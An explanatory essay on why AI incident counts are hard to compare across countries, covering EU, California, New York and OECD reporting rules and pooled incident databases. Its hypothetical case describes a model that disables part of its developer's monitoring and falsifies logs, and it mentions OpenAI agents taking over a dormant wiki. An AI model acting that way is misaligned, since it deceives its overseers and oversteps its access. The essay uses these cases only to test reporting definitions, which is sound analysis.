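Governments tend to defend their own counts because every death in them has a police file, whereas nobody can name the extra people in an estimate. Regression estimates also rely heavily on data from other countries. India has particular reason to doubt the WHO's estimates. The WHO's previous report estimated about 299,000 deaths there in 2016, and its figure for five years later was more than a quarter lower, even though the official count had risen slightly. Changes in data and method probably explain much of that fall.

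The estimates are still the better basis for comparing countries, since police coverage varies so much. In Bamako, the police recorded only an estimated 58% of road deaths. But such estimates are too uncertain to rank China and India on a difference of two deaths per 100,000.

The 30-day rule works because police everywhere can usually recognise a death and a crash. With AI incidents, it is harder to tell whether the system contributed to the death, and a time limit wouldn't settle that.

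### What AI companies have to report

Lawmakers have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but their concerns differ. The table compares four sets of rules. "Provider" is the EU's term for the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and frontier developers are those that train the most capable models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
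|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they signed the code | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What they report | Serious harm of four kinds | The same kinds of harm, when their model is involved | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same as California |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
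| Recipient | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | August 2026, with little effect yet | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The AI Act's four kinds of harm are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues explain that Article 73 allows two days to report infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. The code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model. It sets specific deadlines for a duty in Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of these models to report "without undue delay" whether or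 not they signed the code.

California's list is much narrower in some respects and broader in others. It has four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after developers lose control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York originally had its own definition, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's in the final version.

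China's 2023 rules for generative AI also include a reporting duty. Wei and Heim describe it as covering "illegal content", so a Chinese total would measure something different.

### How the EU's postponement affects Article 73

In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays three sections of the Act until December 2027 for most such systems and until August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the general date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text.

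Article 73 probably has little effect yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The EU also postponed the duty of deployers, the organisations that use a system, to tell the provider about serious incidents. Until that duty applies, a provider may not learn that its product hurt someone. By contrast, National Law Review lists the reporting duties for general-purpose models among those the EU did not delay.

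The final guidance also determines how companies interpret "serious". The European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Analysts comparing reports from different years should record which version of the guidance the companies were using.

Three other provisions will affect the counts once companies start reporting.

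The first is an exemption for older products. A high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If companies replaced a fifth of their systems each year, and old and new systems did equal harm, reportable incidents would rise from 20% of the total to 100% over five years without any change in the harm.

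The amendment also changes where some reports go. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it generally reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If each country then published the reports it received, incidents in Spain and Poland involving an American company with an Irish legal representative could appear in the Irish figures. A shared record should have a separate field for the country where the harm happened.

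AI in machinery is now covered by separate legislation. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Calculating a national total for injuries from factory robots may therefore require combining reports from two legal regimes.

### One event under several definitions

Suppose a developer in California uses its own frontier model to maintain internal software. The model switches off part of the monitoring system and writes false log entries to hide this. Engineers notice two days later. Nobody has been hurt, and no data have left the company.

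| Scheme | Does this event count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | There is no serious harm, and this isn't a high-risk system on the market |
| EU code | Probably not | There is no serious harm, though the developer should treat it as a near miss |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if it materially increased catastrophic risk | The model deceived its developer outside a test |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes from 2027, on the same condition | The definition is the same |
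| OECD definition | As a hazard, if it could plausibly have led to harm | No harm occurred |
| AI Incident Database | As a near harm or an issue, if someone publishes it | Editors need a public source |

If a French hospital uses another company's frontier model to prioritise patients, and one patient dies because the system ranked the case as minor, that is a serious incident under Article 73 once the high-risk rules apply. It isn't one in California, because a single death is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

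If these were the only two events of the year, regulators in the EU and California would each receive one report. Someone comparing the totals might think both reports were about the same event, when they were about different ones.

Companies may also report events that they don't have to. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the event doesn't obviously meet the legal definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. The EU code encourages such filings by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Conversely, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for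 sharing AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Even the Commission has incomplete information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened and where the EU was affected. Comparing countries requires both answers for every company.

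### The OECD's common form

The OECD has tried to make reports comparable by standardising the form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own AI incidents monitor, its classification of AI systems and its portal for product recalls. They kept 10 criteria found in at least three of them and added 19 to fill gaps. They argue that countries should agree on a form before setting up reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes later would be costly.

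Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

| Mandatory | Optional (examples) |
|---|---|
| Title | Date of first known occurrence |
| Description | Country where it happened |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Name and version of the system |
| Who is submitting the report | Developer or deployer |
| Supporting material | Number of people affected |
| Severity | Industry |
| Type of harm | Level of autonomy |

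The short mandatory list makes it easy for the public to file a report. But the date, the country and the name of the system are optional, and these are the main facts an analyst needs to compare countries or find duplicates. Perset and colleagues allow national authorities to make more criteria mandatory, and the authorities should start with these three.

Some answer options also combine things an analyst would want to separate. One option for how the system relates to the incident covers both overreliance and intentional misuse, so an accident and a crime can get the same code. The severity options run from hazard through incident to disaster, with no separate value for near misses. Several other criteria are checkboxes, so blanks are ambiguous. The industry field is better because it uses an international standard that national statisticians already know.

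Even if a shared form makes individual records comparable, the totals won't be comparable if countries require reports of different events. In this invented example, two countries use the same form and have the same harms, but country A requires reports only of serious harm, while country B requires reports of any harm.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms | 100 | 100 |
| Other harms | 900 | 900 |
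| Reports of serious harms | 80 | 80 |
| Reports of other harms | 0 | 450 |
| Total reports | 80 | 530 |

Country B appears to have more than six times as many incidents. With a common severity field, an analyst can select only the serious harms and find that both countries have the same number. This works because A's rules cover a subset of the events that B's rules cover, and companies in both countries report 80% of serious harms. It also requires both countries to define "serious" the same way, and the OECD leaves that definition to each of them. For the EU and California, this method would leave very few kinds of event to compare.

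Perset and colleagues consider national variation partly useful because it can show how people in different places perceive incidents. That is a reasonable use of the data, but it is different from using the data to determine where AI does more harm.

### Pooling AI databases

Public databases don't depend on national reporting laws, but they do depend on news coverage, which can also distort comparisons between countries. Mengesha and colleagues warn that these databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events that the press reports in English. Perset and colleagues describe the OECD's monitor as using reputable outlets selected by web traffic, which favours countries with large media markets. Editors' choices also affect coverage, as with the AI Incident Database's cluster of records from Kosovo.

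Language can affect the coding as well as the coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, used a second language model to check 375 statements against the articles from which the first had extracted them. The second model rated 86.7% as faithful, and the errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. If a country's records come mostly from translated or non-English news, its apparent differences from other countries may partly reflect such errors.

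That study also illustrates what happens when researchers combine databases. It used 9,705 entries, each represented by one article:

| Source | Entries | Share of all entries | Share of response labels in the study's new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | 12% | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | 15% | 37.1% |
| OECD monitor | 7,027 | 72% | 41.9% |

The last column covers responses such as lawsuits, fines, product restrictions and denials, which an earlier taxonomy of risk controls didn't have as separate categories. Combining all the labels gives about 40%, close to the OECD monitor's figure because the monitor supplies most of the data. The simple average of the three sources is 38.6%. The gap between the two results is small, but it could be large for a category that the databases define differently, such as potential harm. Reporting each source separately, as this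 study did, lets readers check the size of the gap.

The researchers didn't remove duplicates across the databases. The 9,705 entries would be 9,705 incidents if each described a different event. If the OECD monitor included every incident in the two smaller databases, there would be only 7,027. Duplicates within the monitor would reduce both numbers.

Duplicates also give famous incidents extra weight. Suppose 500 incidents are in all three databases and there is no other overlap. They would make up 1,500 of the 9,705 entries, or 15%, but only 500 of the 8,705 distinct incidents, or 6%. Since famous cases are more likely to lead to lawsuits and public denials, the pooled data could overstate how common those responses are. This matters less for the study's main purpose, finding kinds of response that the earlier taxonomy lacked, because one good example of each is enough.

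Before counting incidents, analysts should link entries that describe the same incident and keep one row per incident, with a column for each source. They could then count each incident once and see which ones each source missed.

### A minimum for comparable figures

Countries and databases don't need identical taxonomies for their figures to be comparable. They need four things.

Databases should share a small core of fields. In addition to the basic fields on harm, purpose and intent, every record should give the date and country of the harm and name the AI system. Deaths should have their own category because they are the easiest harm to compare. Records should also state how the event became known, so that analysts can separate compulsory reports from news stories. All of these fields need a value for "unknown".

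As with a revision, each category added locally should fit inside a single core category, so that it can be merged back into the core for comparison. A regulator might, for example, split violations of rights into biased hiring, biased lending and wrongful arrest. A local category for "harm to workers" would include both injuries and discrimination, so it belongs in a separate field.

**A published mapping.** Each country or database should publish a table that connects its categories to the core and marks the ones that don't convert cleanly. Part of it might look like this:

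| Local category | Core category | Further work needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU: breach of fundamental-rights law | Harm occurred; rights | None |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | Harm occurred; death, physical or psychological | Separate the three |
| California: deception that increases catastrophic risk | Near miss or potential harm only | Read each report |
| OECD: hazard | Near miss or potential harm only | Read each record |

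Where reading every record would take too long, analysts can code a sample under both definitions and calculate a ratio, as they do when a classification is revised. Converting from a broader definition to a narrower one is safest. Statisticians can scale up a count of road deaths within 24 hours of a crash because they know roughly how many people die later, but nobody knows how many rights violations there are for each death involving AI.

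For each country, a database should publish a statement of coverage that lists the languages and sources that editors or software searched, the reporting duties in force and the systems they covered, the share of records with no country recorded, and any estimate of how much people there use AI. An invented entry might read: "Portugal, 2028. News in Portuguese and English. Compulsory reports for new high-risk systems only, not shared with this database. 12 incidents."

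These statements also show what a zero means. A country should have a zero in the table if editors searched its news thoroughly and found no incidents. If nobody searched, its entry should be blank and it shouldn't appear in any ranking.
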